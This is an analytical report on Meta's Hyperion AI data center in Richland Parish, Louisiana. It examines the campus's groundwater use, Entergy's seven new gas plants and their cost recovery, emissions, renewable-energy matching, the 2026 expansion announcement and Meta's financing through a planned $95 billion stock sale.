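The water will come from the Mississippi River Alluvial Aquifer, which also supplies nearby farms and towns. It is one of the most heavily pumped aquifers in Louisiana. Liquid circulating through closed pipes will carry heat away from the servers, and fans will help remove the heat. Meta says it will need to add water only when the temperature is above 90 degrees and the wind blows in a particular pattern. It expects to need none for more than half the year. On days when the campus does use water, it will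 use an average of at least 3 million gallons.

Meta's *Advancing Water Stewardship in Our Data Center Communities* (2025) describes a typical closed-loop design that needs no water for cooling. Meta expects a data center with that design in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, to use less water a year than two restaurants. It estimates that the Richland Parish campus will use far more.

Henry Thornton, a Meta manager, said in February 2026 that the campus would use about as much water as the 2,500 acres of irrigated farmland it replaced, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Meta leader addresses Louisiana data center water usage concerns* (2026). That would mean farmers pumped about 8 inches of water a year onto the land, which is plausible for cotton or soybeans. If Thornton is right, the campus would put little extra strain on the aquifer.

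Meta has registered wells that can pump more than 23 million gallons a day, about 15 times the average it expects to use. Meta says it needs the higher limit for very hot weather. Frank Tsai, director of the Louisiana Water Resources Research Institute at Louisiana State University, said pumping the expected average probably wouldn't harm the aquifer. In his team's simulation of 17 years of pumping at the maximum rate, groundwater fell by more than 65 feet under parts of the site. Agricultural wells didn't run dry, but farmers would pay more to pump from a greater depth, and Tsai said some households with shallow wells should worry about their drinking water.

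That simulation is a worst case, since Meta has no obvious reason to pump at the maximum rate every day, but no one has the authority to stop it from doing so. In 2024 state officials warned Laidley that nine proposed wells could lower the water table, reduce water quality and cause the land to sink. Meta scaled back its plans, and in 2025 the state registered six wells, saying they should not harm other users. A spokesperson for the state's energy department said it had no authority to do more than give such warnings. Louisiana doesn't require industrial users to report how much water they pump, though Meta has volunteered to do so for its first five years of operation.

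Meta made its estimate before it announced the expansion to 5 GW. WBRZ, a Baton Rouge television station, still gave the figure as 500 to 600 million gallons in its July 2026 report on the larger campus. If water use grew in proportion to the power of the computers, it would reach roughly 1.2 to 1.5 billion gallons a year. That is less than a fifth of the registered maximum. The new buildings may use a different cooling system, but unless they used very little water, Thornton's comparison with farmland would no longer hold.

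These figures also leave out the water that gas plants use to generate the data center's electricity. Entergy said water for two of the plants would come from Delhi. A closed-loop system saves water at the data center but uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, and the water used to generate that extra electricity offsets some of the saving. U.S. data centers used about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023 and another 211 billion through electricity generation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In a handout about its data center in Los Lunas, New Mexico, Meta notes that renewable power uses far less water than fossil fuels.

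### What Meta means by returning the water

Meta has promised to "return" 100 percent of the water the campus consumes to the Boeuf, Tensas and Lower Mississippi watersheds. It does this by paying for projects elsewhere in a watershed, such as restoring forests or helping farmers irrigate more efficiently, rather than by pumping water back into the aquifer. Specialists estimate how much water each project saves or adds, and independent third parties check the work.

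Meta expects restoring 2,000 acres of pine forest in Texas to provide 44 million gallons of water a year, so it would need 12 or 13 projects of that size to offset 550 million gallons. Meta has also committed to restoring a 316-acre cattle pasture at Bayou Pierre. BIZ Magazine (2025) describes the site as near the data center, but it is in the Red River watershed, which isn't one of the three that Meta named.

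These projects can be worthwhile without helping the campus's neighbors. Restoring a wetland 50 miles away won't raise the water level in a shallow well beside the campus. Meta helped Delhi more directly by drilling another well and connecting it to the town's main line. Washington told The Advocate he felt "pretty good" about the water supply, but said no one would really know the effects until the campus was fully running.

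The evidence from Meta's older data centers is mixed. In Kuna, Idaho, the company spent more than $70 million on a water and wastewater plant and gave it to the city. In Georgia, The New York Times reported that the taps of families living next to a Meta data center had gone dry, though Meta disputed that it was responsible. The Georgia case is a good reason to measure the wells around Holly Ridge before the campus opens, because otherwise neither side will be able to prove what changed. Older sites are an imperfect guide because they are smaller. The one in Los Lunas covers 750 acres (Anderson, 2025, *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth*), a third of the area of the original Richland Parish site.

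### When the builders leave

Most of the changes so far come from construction. The dump trucks, the crowded RV parks and the tax on building materials should largely disappear when it ends. The use of cooling water and the roughly 1,000 permanent jobs promised by Meta will come when the data center is operating. The expansion prolongs the building boom, and Palermo gives 2032 as the expected completion date.

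Some people have planned for the end of construction. Kayla Caskey built a 12-space RV park on her family's land and hopes to earn back the cost while the workers are there. She told Goldman that afterward "it may just be land out there again." Cleveland expects some lasting growth from suppliers. He said Faith Technologies, which does data center work, would invest $80 million and create 200 jobs in neighboring Ouachita Parish.

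Sanders, whose small food business has gained from the project, thinks the data center will probably be good for the area, but she cried when Meta announced it. "It's not the country anymore," she said. Allen, who is also a children's pastor, acknowledges the lights and noise but thinks the project gives young people a reason to stay. He said they had been moving away because there was nothing for them in the parish.

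Local leaders don't expect tax receipts to stay this high. Lake reports that Scott Franklin, a director of the parish chamber of commerce, told The Wall Street Journal that "sales tax at that level may be somewhat temporary". Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Data Center in Louisiana* also links the higher receipts and the bonuses to construction. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that collections should keep rising for three to five years while construction continues. After that, Meta's largest regular purchases will probably be replacement servers, which are exempt from sales tax.

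If sales tax receipts fell from their recent pace of $57 million a year to the $21 million collected in 2025, the schools' share would drop from about $30 million to $11 million. Meta's payments in lieu of property tax could make up some of the difference, depending on their size and how the parish divides them. Paying teachers bonuses is a fairly prudent way to spend temporary revenue, because the district can reduce a bonus much more easily than a salary.

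## Late 2025 to March 2026: more land and the agreement for seven more gas plants

Meta was buying land for a second phase of the campus while investors were buying bonds to pay for the first. Goldman (2026) reported in *Meta's Hyperion AI data center will sprawl* that the company had acquired about 1,400 acres just west of the original 2,250-acre site. Her sources said Meta bought the land from George B. Franklin & Sons, a local landowner, in about October or November 2025. Goldman saw heavy equipment and utility markings there. The parish assessor's records still listed the Franklins as owners, but staff said new deeds can take a while to appear. Meta declined to comment.

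The original 2,250 acres and the new 1,400 add up to 3,650, which is the better figure for the enlarged site. The 3,200 acres that also appears in reports may come from multiplying the original site's dimensions. Goldman describes that site as nearly five miles long and a mile wide, and a full rectangle of five miles by one would cover 3,200 acres. The new land is also easy to confuse with the state's old Franklin Farm tract, which the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Huge Gas Plant Eyed To Power Mystery $5B Louisiana Data Center* gives as 1,400 acres, but that tract was already part of the original site.

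### What Entergy would build

Entergy applied to the Commission for seven more gas plants on March 25, 2026, according to the Madison Journal's *Filing notice*, and announced the agreement with Meta two days later. It was the first application under the Lightning directive, the Commission's new fast-track procedure. The customer is Evest LLC, a second Meta subsidiary with its own power contract.

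Much of the application is confidential. The most detailed public account comes from an opponent, Burgess (2026), a consultant who testified for the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists. The table uses Entergy's figures as he cites them.

| Plants | Capacity | Target date | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richland 1 and 2 | 1,508 MW | March 2030 | $3.49 billion |
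| Richland 3 and 4 | 1,508 MW | October 2030 | $3.62 billion |
| Pointe Coupee 1 and 2 | 1,508 MW | December 2030 | $5.80 billion, including unit 3 |
| Pointe Coupee 3 | 754 MW | June 2031 | Included above |
| All seven | 5,278 MW | | $12.91 billion |

The Richland plants would be near the campus, but Pointe Coupee Parish is more than 100 miles to the south, near Baton Rouge, so Entergy also needs to move power north. It plans to build about 240 miles of 500-kilovolt line. About 150 miles would run within Louisiana, and the other 90 would connect the north of the state to El Dorado, Arkansas.

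The plan includes three batteries. Entergy would build two of them, Bogalusa West and Cypress Harvest, by the end of 2028. Each could supply 200 MW for four hours. Burgess lists the third, from the developer DESRI, at 360 MW.

Entergy also listed "nuclear power uprates", which raise the output of existing reactors, among the investments Meta would pay for. The state has since named Waterford 3 as the reactor. *Entergy's Meta-pocalypse* (2026), a slide presentation by the Alliance for Affordable Energy, puts the cost of that work at $68.7 million but lists it among requests that would raise everyone's bills. Entergy and the presentation may be describing different parts of the cost. Meta and Entergy also agreed to explore new nuclear power but did not commit to building any.

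The power contract starts in 2028, two years before the first of the seven plants is due. Meta's demand at the second site should reach its full contracted level in September 2031. In the meantime, Entergy would rely on its other plants and purchased power. Burgess counts 1,236 MW of existing and already planned resources serving the second site in 2030.

Meta had still not announced an expansion when Entergy asked regulators to approve more gas plants. Meta's Rachel Peterson said the campus had "the potential to scale up to 5GW" and called Entergy's application one of several things an expansion would need.

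### What "full cost of service" covers

Entergy said it had structured the agreement so that Meta would pay its "full cost of service". It presented this as part of Fair Share Plus, its pledge that large customers will cover their own costs and provide some benefit to everyone else. The pledge is company policy, so what Meta owes depends on the contract.

Under the contract, Evest owes a minimum monthly bill for 20 years. Entergy set the bill to recover the plants' non-fuel costs: construction, returns to lenders and shareholders, fixed operating costs, taxes and insurance. The amount is confidential, but Burgess treats $91 million a year as 5 percent of it, which implies about $1.8 billion a year. That is more than half of the $3.3 billion a year that Entergy Louisiana could collect from all its customers in 2025 for non-fuel costs.

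The second contract's terms are better for other customers than those of the first as filed. The first runs for 15 years and lets Meta leave with 12 months' notice, while the second runs for 20 years and requires three years' notice. *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) gives the length of the contracts as 15 years, which is true only of the first.

| Cost | How Entergy would recover it |
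|---|---|
| Seven gas plants and three batteries | Rates, offset by Meta's minimum bill for 20 years |
| The 90-mile line to Arkansas, shorter connecting lines and nine switching stations | A payment from Meta in advance |
| The 150-mile line and its switching station, $1.46 billion | Rates, offset by Meta's minimum bill for 20 years |
| Gas, pipeline reservations and major plant maintenance | A fuel charge that all customers pay according to use |

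Entergy's announcement uses the phrase "paid for by Meta" for two different arrangements. Meta pays for the Arkansas line up front, and Entergy earns nothing on it. Entergy pays for the plants and the longer line, then earns a return on them while Meta pays the bill over time. Arbaje (2026) estimates in *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* that shareholders would make about $8 billion in profit on the projects over 20 years.

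If Meta leaves when the contract ends in 2048, other customers could have to pay the remaining cost of the plants. Entergy wants to spread the cost of the Richland plants over 20 years and the Pointe Coupee plants over 32. By 2048, the Richland plants will be about 18 years old, with a tenth of their cost ($0.7 billion) unpaid, and the Pointe Coupee plants will be about 17 years old, with nearly half of theirs ($2.7 billion) unpaid. The $3.4 billion total matches Arbaje's, which he based on Entergy's estimate that Meta's payments would cover about 75 percent of the cost of the plants and batteries.

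As under the first contract, the minimum bill does not cover fuel. Meta would pay for fuel through the charge that all customers pay, at the average cost across Entergy's plants. That charge would also include major maintenance, at about $10.3 million a year for each new plant, or $72 million for all seven.

Burgess objects that Meta would pay the average cost of fuel, not the extra cost it causes. In an invented example, existing customers use 60 million megawatt-hours a year at a fuel cost of $30 each, and Meta adds 40 million at $35. Everyone, including Meta, then pays the average of $32, so existing customers pay $120 million a year more. They could instead pay less, because new combined-cycle plants burn less gas per megawatt-hour than old ones.

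The cost of delivering the gas may matter more. Entergy has to reserve pipeline space whether or not it uses it, and it said the Pointe Coupee plants would probably need a new pipeline. In Richland Parish, a pipeline company wants to build a 13-mile line for Entergy's plants (Singerman, 2026, *Data centers' AI boom spurs new natural gas power plans*). If Meta used less power than planned, other customers would pay a larger share of these fixed costs, and the minimum bill doesn't protect them from that.

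"Full cost of service" therefore fairly describes most of what the plants will cost during the 20 years. It doesn't cover the balance left in 2048, and it covers fuel only if the average price is close to the actual cost of serving Meta's demand.

### Where the $2 billion comes from

Entergy said the agreement would save its other customers about $2 billion over 20 years. Samrat Datta, who also analyzed the first three plants, made the forecast. He compared a future in which Entergy serves the second site and builds everything in the application with one in which it does neither. He converted the differences to present value in 2026 dollars.

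Serving Meta brings in about $30.4 billion in benefits, mostly Meta's payments for power and fuel, and costs about $28.5 billion, for a saving of $1.968 billion. To get that figure, Datta assumed that Meta would renew the contract in 2048 and finish paying for the plants. If Meta leaves, other customers pay the balance and the saving falls to $991 million.

At an assumed discount rate of 6 percent, $3.4 billion of unpaid costs in 2048 is worth about $940 million in 2026, close to the $977 million difference between Datta's two results. About half of the saving that Entergy advertised therefore depends on a renewal that Meta hasn't agreed to.

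The saving is also small, at about 6.5 percent of the total benefits if Meta renews and about 3.5 percent of the costs if it doesn't. Entergy told the opponents that it hadn't tested what would happen if Meta used less power than expected. In June 2026, Entergy corrected three errors in Datta's spreadsheet. Burgess says one of them, a formula that used the wrong row, changed the net benefit by about 100 percent.

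If Entergy spread $1.968 billion evenly over its 1.1 million customers, each would save about $1,800 in total, or $90 a year. The savings probably won't be even, since a refinery uses far more electricity than a house. Entergy said it hadn't studied how the benefit would divide among households, businesses and industry. Burgess worries that much of it could go to large industrial customers, which include Meta's first subsidiary, Laidley.

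The Alliance for Affordable Energy takes a harsher view. Its presentation lists only one firm benefit, the money that Meta and Entergy will each give to The Power to Care, a program that helps vulnerable customers with their bills. The Alliance argues that the rest is revenue at risk set against basic costs. Entergy put the program's total at $120 million, or $3 million a year from each company for 20 years. Meta will also provide $140 million for energy efficiency. These sums are much more certain than Datta's forecast, but they are a small part of $2 billion. The Alliance goes too far in treating the rest as worthless, because the minimum bill is a real obligation.

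### Does it add to the $650 million?

Entergy said the $2 billion it claims for the second agreement is "in addition to" the $650 million it had previously announced, which brings its claim for both agreements to $2.65 billion. This is consistent with Datta's second analysis, which isolates the effect of the second site.

Adding the $650 million and $2 billion figures is still questionable. The $650 million probably comes from Datta's first analysis, which was based on Meta leaving in 2041, while the $2 billion is based on Meta staying beyond 2048. Both could happen only if Meta gave up its power contract for one half of the campus and kept the other half running. If Meta leaves when each contract ends, the total is about $1.64 billion.

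Even that may count some benefits twice. In the first analysis, much of the saving came from using Meta's three plants in place of others that Entergy would have needed in the 2040s. The second also counts the value of spare capacity that could replace future plants. Entergy can avoid building a given plant only once, and the public versions of the two analyses don't show whether Datta allowed for this.

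### What ten plants cost

Blum reported in March that all ten plants would cost nearly $11 billion. In August, Singerman reported that the seven new ones alone would cost $12.9 billion, which matches Entergy's application. Adding the original $3.2 billion estimate for the first three brings the total to about $16.1 billion.

Blum doesn't explain the lower figure, but may have assumed that the new plants would cost the same as the old ones. At $3.2 billion for three, ten would cost $10.7 billion. The new plants cost much more. The Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) cited an Entergy estimate of $1.193 billion for each of the first two plants beside the campus. The new Richland plants are the same size and average $1.78 billion, about 49 percent more. The Pointe Coupee plants average $1.93 billion.

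The total could rise further. Entergy based its prices for five of the seven plants on early estimates that engineers expect to revise, and it allowed only about 5 percent for unexpected costs. By May 2026, its estimate for the first three plants and their transmission had risen 11.7 percent, from $3.96 billion to $4.42 billion.

Burgess estimates that the second project, including the batteries and the longer power line, will cost about $15.8 billion. The Alliance's slides list $71.2 billion, with no breakdown. That can't be the construction cost, and the figure isn't useful as an estimate because it's unclear what else it includes.

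### Seven and a half gigawatts of plants for five gigawatts of computers

The ten plants could generate 7,540 MW, about 50 percent more than the 5 GW that the computers would use. Cooling, losses and reserves account for some of the gap, but their share depends on the campus's total demand, which is confidential.

Burgess estimated in his testimony that 385 MW of energy savings would equal about 9 percent of the second site's maximum demand, which implies a maximum of about 4.3 GW. The first site would need roughly 2.6 GW, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn't Want Louisianans to Know*. Together they would need about 6.9 GW, 38 percent more than the computers alone. That seems like a lot for cooling and power losses. Meta may have reserved more power than it expects to use or be leaving room for more computers.

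| Assumed peak demand of the campus | Basis | Capacity of the ten plants above that demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 GW | IEEFA's comparison with New Orleans | 57 percent |
| 6.0 GW | 5 GW of computers plus 20 percent | 26 percent |
| 6.9 GW | Burgess's percentage plus the first site | 9 percent |

IEEFA gives the lowest estimate, that the campus would draw about four times the peak demand of New Orleans, or 4.8 GW if the city's peak is 1,200 MW. That is probably too low, because it is slightly less than the announced capacity of the computers. If the campus drew 6.9 GW, the plants would leave a smaller reserve than a grid normally needs, and Entergy would have to make up the difference with batteries or other plants. If it drew 6 GW, they would leave a comfortable surplus.

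Burgess says Entergy's analysis shows surplus capacity across its system after 2031, though the amount is redacted. Entergy considers this a benefit because it could sell the surplus or use it to avoid building something else. Burgess replies that by this reasoning a utility should always build more. A surplus is valuable only if someone needs it, and other utilities that built for data centers could have surplus capacity at the same time.

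Either way, the ten plants equal 69 percent of Entergy Louisiana's current generating capacity, which is 10,927 MW according to the Alliance's slides. The industrial customers warned in 2025 that the first site, at about 2.6 GW, would raise Entergy's needs in the state by 30 percent, which suggests that its present peak demand is probably around 8.7 GW. On that basis, a campus drawing 6.9 GW would add nearly 80 percent to the peak. Blum reports that the ten plants would increase the whole state's generating capacity by more than 30 percent.

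### How far 2,500 MW of solar would go

Meta's company-wide policy is to match all the electricity it uses in a year with clean or renewable energy. To do this, a company adds up the megawatt-hours it has used and buys or funds an equal number from sources such as solar farms. Those sources don't have to generate the power at the same time or in the same place that the company uses electricity. Extra solar power generated in Texas at noon can count against electricity that a Louisiana data center gets from a gas plant at midnight.

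Entergy announced in March that Meta would "help fund up to" 2,500 MW of new renewable resources, but the announcement didn't include a promise to match the campus's electricity use. The first agreement allowed for another 1,500 MW of solar, for a possible total of 4,000 MW.

Solar farms produce nothing at night and less than their full capacity for much of the day. At the table's assumed average of 25 percent of capacity, 2,500 MW of solar would produce about 5.5 million megawatt-hours a year.

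| Average power use of the campus | Use in a year | Share matched by 2,500 MW | Share matched by 4,000 MW | Solar needed to match it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GW | 35 million MWh | 16 percent | 25 percent | 16 GW |
| 5 GW | 44 million MWh | 13 percent | 20 percent | 20 GW |
| 6 GW | 53 million MWh | 10 percent | 17 percent | 24 GW |

Meta could still satisfy its policy by buying renewable energy elsewhere, which would reduce emissions there if the purchases led to new solar or wind farms. But the projects in this agreement would match only about an eighth of the campus's likely electricity use.

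Entergy also has to get the solar farms built. The Alliance says the utility had permission for 3,000 MW of renewables for almost two years but had only 271 MW to show for it by May 2026. Entergy has blamed high bids for its slow progress. The gas plants, by contrast, have sites, prices and opening dates.

### Emissions

The Alliance estimates that Meta's gas plants would emit about 26 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Its slides list Louisiana's three largest current emitters (a fertilizer complex, a gas export terminal and a power station), which together emit about 24 million tons a year.

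The slides don't show how the Alliance got its estimate, but it is easy to approximate. An efficient combined-cycle plant emits about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If all ten plants ran at full power all year, they would generate 66 million megawatt-hours and emit 26 million tons. No plant runs that much, because all of them need maintenance, but at 80 percent of full output they would emit about 21 million tons.

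The campus alone, at an average of 5 GW, would account for about 17.5 million tons of that. If 2,500 MW of solar displaced gas power, it would avoid about 2.2 million tons. The new plants could also replace some output from older ones that burn more fuel, so the region's emissions would rise by less than the new plants emit. Leaks from gas wells and pipelines would add to the total. Even with generous allowances for solar and the replaced output, the agreement would add many millions of tons a year.

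Griffin and Saul (2026), in *Meta Funds Seven Gas Plants to Power Biggest Data Center*, wrote that the deal increases Meta's reliance on fossil fuels. Tom's Hardware's *Meta to fund seven new natural gas power plants* mocked the company's climate goals as "hot air". IEEFA says the plants would commit the region to gas for decades and leave customers exposed to increases in gas prices. Gas already provides more than 70 percent of Louisiana's electricity, compared with about 43 percent nationally, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Wants to Fast-Track Gas Plants for Meta Data Center*.

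Peterson's statement in Entergy's announcement was about ensuring that Meta had enough power and that other customers didn't pay for it, and didn't mention emissions. Entergy argues that the campus needs gas plants because it uses power around the clock. Its witness Nicholas Owens said that wind or solar with enough batteries to meet this need would not be feasible. He is probably right about replacing all seven plants by 2031. But Entergy didn't model a mix with fewer gas plants and more solar and storage, so its analysis can't show that the campus needs all seven.

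Entergy also said the plants could be fitted with carbon capture, which separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust for underground storage. Its witness Jeremy Halland testified that no gas-fired combined-cycle plant in the United States had successfully done this, and that cost was usually the obstacle. Burgess found no estimate in the application of what carbon capture would cost at these plants, and no provision for Meta to pay for it.

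## July 2026: what Meta announced and what was new

Meta confirmed the expansion on July 13, 2026, more than three months after Entergy applied to build the gas plants for it. In a post headed "Teachers and Local Businesses Win", Meta put the investment at more than $50 billion and the campus's computing capacity at 5 GW. It promised more than 1,000 permanent jobs, over $1 billion for local roads, water and wastewater systems, and $5 million for scholarships at Louisiana Delta Community College. Most of the post is about school bonuses and local businesses, and very little is about the data center itself.

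In a release the same day, Louisiana Economic Development added some missing details: nearly 10 million square feet of buildings, 7,500 construction workers at the peak and an estimated 1,900 indirect jobs.

Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said it was important "to speak very openly about some concerns that people have", according to Axios' *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center*. Governor Landry said Louisiana's citizens wouldn't pay for the project and in fact "are paid", because their electricity bills would be lower. He was relying on Entergy's forecast of $2 billion in savings, about half of which depends on Meta renewing its power contract in 2048.

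### How the price rose

| Date | Source of the figure | Price | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Meta and the state | $10 billion | 4 million square feet, more than 2 GW |
| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | None given | Up to 5 GW over several years |
| August 2025 | President Trump | $50 billion | None given |
| October 2025 | Meta, with Blue Owl | $27 billion | About 2 GW |
| March 2026 | Meta, in Entergy's announcement | None given | "Potential" for 5 GW |
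| July 2026 | Meta and the state | More than $50 billion | Nearly 10 million square feet, 5 GW |

The increase from $10 billion to $27 billion didn't come with a larger campus. Meta announced a capacity of more than 2 GW in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta expands colossal Hyperion AI supercluster plans to 5GW*, and S&P put the campus in the Blue Owl deal at 2.064 GW. Richland Today's *Price tag nearly triples for Meta site* took the new price as a sign of future expansions, which Meta was planning, but the $27 billion covered only the original capacity. More likely, the $10 billion was a low first figure or left out some of the work included in the later one.

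The July spending increase came with a larger campus, but the size of the increase depends on the starting point. Quartz measures from $27 billion, which makes the new spending at least $23 billion. That is a better baseline than the 2024 figure of $10 billion used in Baton Rouge Business Report's *Meta to spend an additional $40B to expand colossal Louisiana data center*, since Meta and its investors had already committed to the $27 billion.

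The $50 billion is almost certainly the total for the campus, because Susan Bourgeois, the head of Louisiana Economic Development, said Meta had expanded its investment fivefold. Meta's own post is ambiguous because it calls "the data center expansion" an investment of more than $50 billion, which could mean $50 billion on top of the earlier money.

On that reading, Blue Owl's funds, not Meta, are responsible for $21.6 billion of the $50 billion. Neither Meta's post nor the state's release mentions the funds, so calling the full amount Meta's investment leaves out a major source of the money.

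The total also looks low for 5 GW. The first 2.064 GW cost about $13 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate the whole campus would cost $65 billion. To keep the total at $50 billion, Meta would have to build the remaining 2.9 GW for $23 billion, or about $8 billion per gigawatt. Some savings are plausible, because the second phase can share roads and other site works with the first. Still, "more than $50 billion" may mean much more, and the stated price could easily rise again. That price also excludes the chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026).

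### Which promises were new

Much of the July announcement confirmed plans that were already public. Zuckerberg's 5 GW target dated from the summer of 2025, as did Trump's $50 billion figure, which was reported in Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Louisiana Data Center to Cost $50 Billion, Trump Says* (2025). Entergy's power agreement dated from March, and Meta had already bought the extra land.

In July 2026, Meta itself committed for the first time to spending more than $50 billion. It also announced a larger building area and updated its promises to the parish. The table compares these details with those in Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site* and Meta's other statements from December 2024.

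| Promise | December 2024 | July 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10 billion | More than $50 billion | 5 times |
| Local roads, water and other infrastructure | More than $200 million | More than $1 billion | 5 times |
| Floor area | 4 million square feet | Nearly 10 million square feet | 2.5 times |
| Permanent jobs | 500 or more | About 1,000 | 2 times |
| Indirect jobs | More than 1,000 | 1,900 | 1.9 times |
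| Construction workers at peak | 5,000 | 7,500 | 1.5 times |

Promised jobs grew much less than spending. In 2024 Meta promised one permanent job for every $20 million of investment, and by July 2026 one for every $50 million. Part of that change comes from the project's low 2024 price. Jobs per gigawatt of computing capacity is a fairer comparison, and it fell from roughly 250 permanent jobs to 200.

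The permanent job total is consistent with the two property tax agreements, each of which gives Meta its largest reduction at 500 jobs. If a job can't count toward both, Meta has to employ about 1,000 people to get the full benefit, which makes the total one of the more believable promises in the announcement. The 1,900 indirect jobs are a state estimate of hiring by other employers, and Meta has no obligation to produce them.

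The state estimated that construction employment would peak at 7,500, but Mahoney had already put the number of construction workers in the parish at more than 7,000 that month. A peak of 7,500 would mean the site was nearly at its busiest before most of the expansion had begun. Either the peak will last for years or the state's estimate is too low, and either would prolong the pressure on roads and housing.

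The $1 billion for infrastructure could matter more to residents than the extra jobs, but the public benefit depends on which projects Meta pays for, and Meta didn't break down the amount. The campus itself needs roads, water mains and wastewater treatment, and a new main for the data center helps its neighbors only if they can connect to it. It's also unclear whether the new total includes the $200 million promised in 2024.

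In December 2024 the state said Meta would match its electricity use with 100 percent clean and renewable energy. The July announcements do not repeat that promise, though matching remains Meta's company-wide policy. They mention only its commitment to fund up to 2.5 GW of clean energy.

### When the campus will be finished

A Meta spokesperson said the campus should reach 2 GW by 2030 and that there was no timeline for the full 5 GW, according to Quartz. Neither Meta's post nor the state's release includes a completion date.

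Meta was already using the 2030 date in 2024, when ITPro's *Meta just unveiled plans to spend $10 billion* reported that the company expected construction of the whole project to take until then. The date now applies to two fifths of the project.

Other accounts give dates for the rest without tracing them to Meta. Palermo expects completion in 2032, but that is also Meta's deadline for creating 300 jobs under the second property tax agreement, so Palermo may have confused the two dates. *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives 2032 as the jobs deadline and 2036 as the completion date, but gives no source for 2036. It also puts the investment at up to $50 billion, when Meta said more than $50 billion, so it's a weak basis for a completion date that appears in neither official announcement.

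The power contract is better evidence of Meta's intentions. Entergy plans to open the last of the seven plants in June 2031, and Meta's demand at the second site should reach its full contracted level that September. After that, Meta's minimum bill would be roughly $1.8 billion a year, by Burgess's figures, so leaving much of the site empty until 2036 would be expensive.

Meta probably wants most of the computers running by about 2032, but that isn't a promise to finish by then, and the Commission hasn't yet approved the power plants. A delay in the power supply would delay the computers too, however quickly contractors put up the buildings.

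### How Meta could pay for the expansion

Meta named no financial partner for the expansion. Deutscher wrote that Blue Owl's role in it was unclear, and Tom's Hardware noted that Meta hadn't explained how the expansion would affect the existing joint venture.

A second venture is one possibility. If outside investors took 80 percent of another $23 billion, they would contribute $18.4 billion and Meta $4.6 billion. Meta was still making such deals in 2026, including one with BlackRock in Texas.

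Meta could also pay for the buildings itself. Spread over six years, $23 billion is less than $4 billion a year, or under 3 percent of what Meta expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. But Meta has to pay for the chips and its other data centers at the same time.

Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast twice after the spring. In its July 29 results, it narrowed the range from $125–145 billion to $130–145 billion (Meta, 2026). In October it raised the lower end again, to $135 billion, according to Gerut's Fortune article *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). The range includes principal payments on finance leases, which work much like loans to buy equipment or buildings.

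Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on capital projects. The table's first three rows come from Meta's results and Gerut's report. The last row assumes that operations bring in about as much cash in the fourth quarter as in the third, and that Meta's spending for the year falls within its forecast.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
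|---|---|---|---|
| First | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion |
| Fourth (illustrative) | $33 billion | $49–59 billion | –$16 billion to –$26 billion |

Cash from operations barely changed over the three quarters, while capital spending rose by about 75%. The fourth-quarter shortfall could be smaller, because Meta expects revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, up from $64.6 billion in the third quarter. But even an extra $10 billion of cash would leave a shortfall of at least $6 billion.

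Meta had $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June to cover this, though it had borrowed $24.9 billion that quarter, raising its long-term debt to $83.7 billion. It had also stopped buying back its own shares, on which it had spent $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025. Meta also faced legal costs. It had agreed to a large settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety, and in October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data privacy scandal, a ruling it plans to appeal.

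### The $95 billion share sale

On October 26 Meta announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock. Hoffman (2026) reported in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* that these would be its first new shares since 2013. The plan had three parts, and most of the money wouldn't arrive soon.

- **Preferred stock, $12.5 billion:** Investors buy securities that turn into ordinary Meta shares in August 2029. Meta said it would use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes".
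- **Ordinary shares, $22.5 billion, later raised to $25 billion:** Meta sold these through forward contracts. Banks can borrow existing shares to sell to investors now, and Meta delivers new shares and collects its money later. It has until November 19, 2027 to settle, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026).
- **Non-voting shares, up to $60 billion:** Meta would sell these gradually on the open market. It hadn't agreed terms for the program and didn't expect to start before early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026).

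Meta had to create the non-voting shares first. Its *Schedule 14C* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, sets January 19, 2027 as their creation date and lists raising capital among their purposes. Companies controlled by Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, approved the change with 56.1 percent of the votes, so other shareholders couldn't have blocked it. Selling ordinary shares would gradually weaken Zuckerberg's control of Meta. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that with non-voting stock he can keep 60.6 percent of the vote while Meta raises money from other investors.

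*Meta to sell up to $95B in stock* (Deutscher, 2026) described the sale as a way to finance Meta's data centers, the largest of which is the Louisiana campus. But the money is for "general corporate purposes" across the company, and none of it is committed to Richland Parish. Meta could use it for chips in Texas or to replace cash it had already spent.

Three of the interested buyers, the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, told Meta they might buy up to $5 billion of the shares between them. They have a good reason to help, because Meta's data center program creates demand for their products. Their interest is therefore weaker evidence that the shares were a good investment than a pension fund's would be.

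### How investors responded

Investors didn't object to the spending at first. The July announcement followed what Tom's Hardware described as Meta's strongest week on the stock market since early 2024, which came after the company released new AI models. The shares reached a 52-week high of $777.59 on September 24. They also rose more than 5 percent in after-hours trading on October 21, when Meta reported strong revenue and negative free cash flow.

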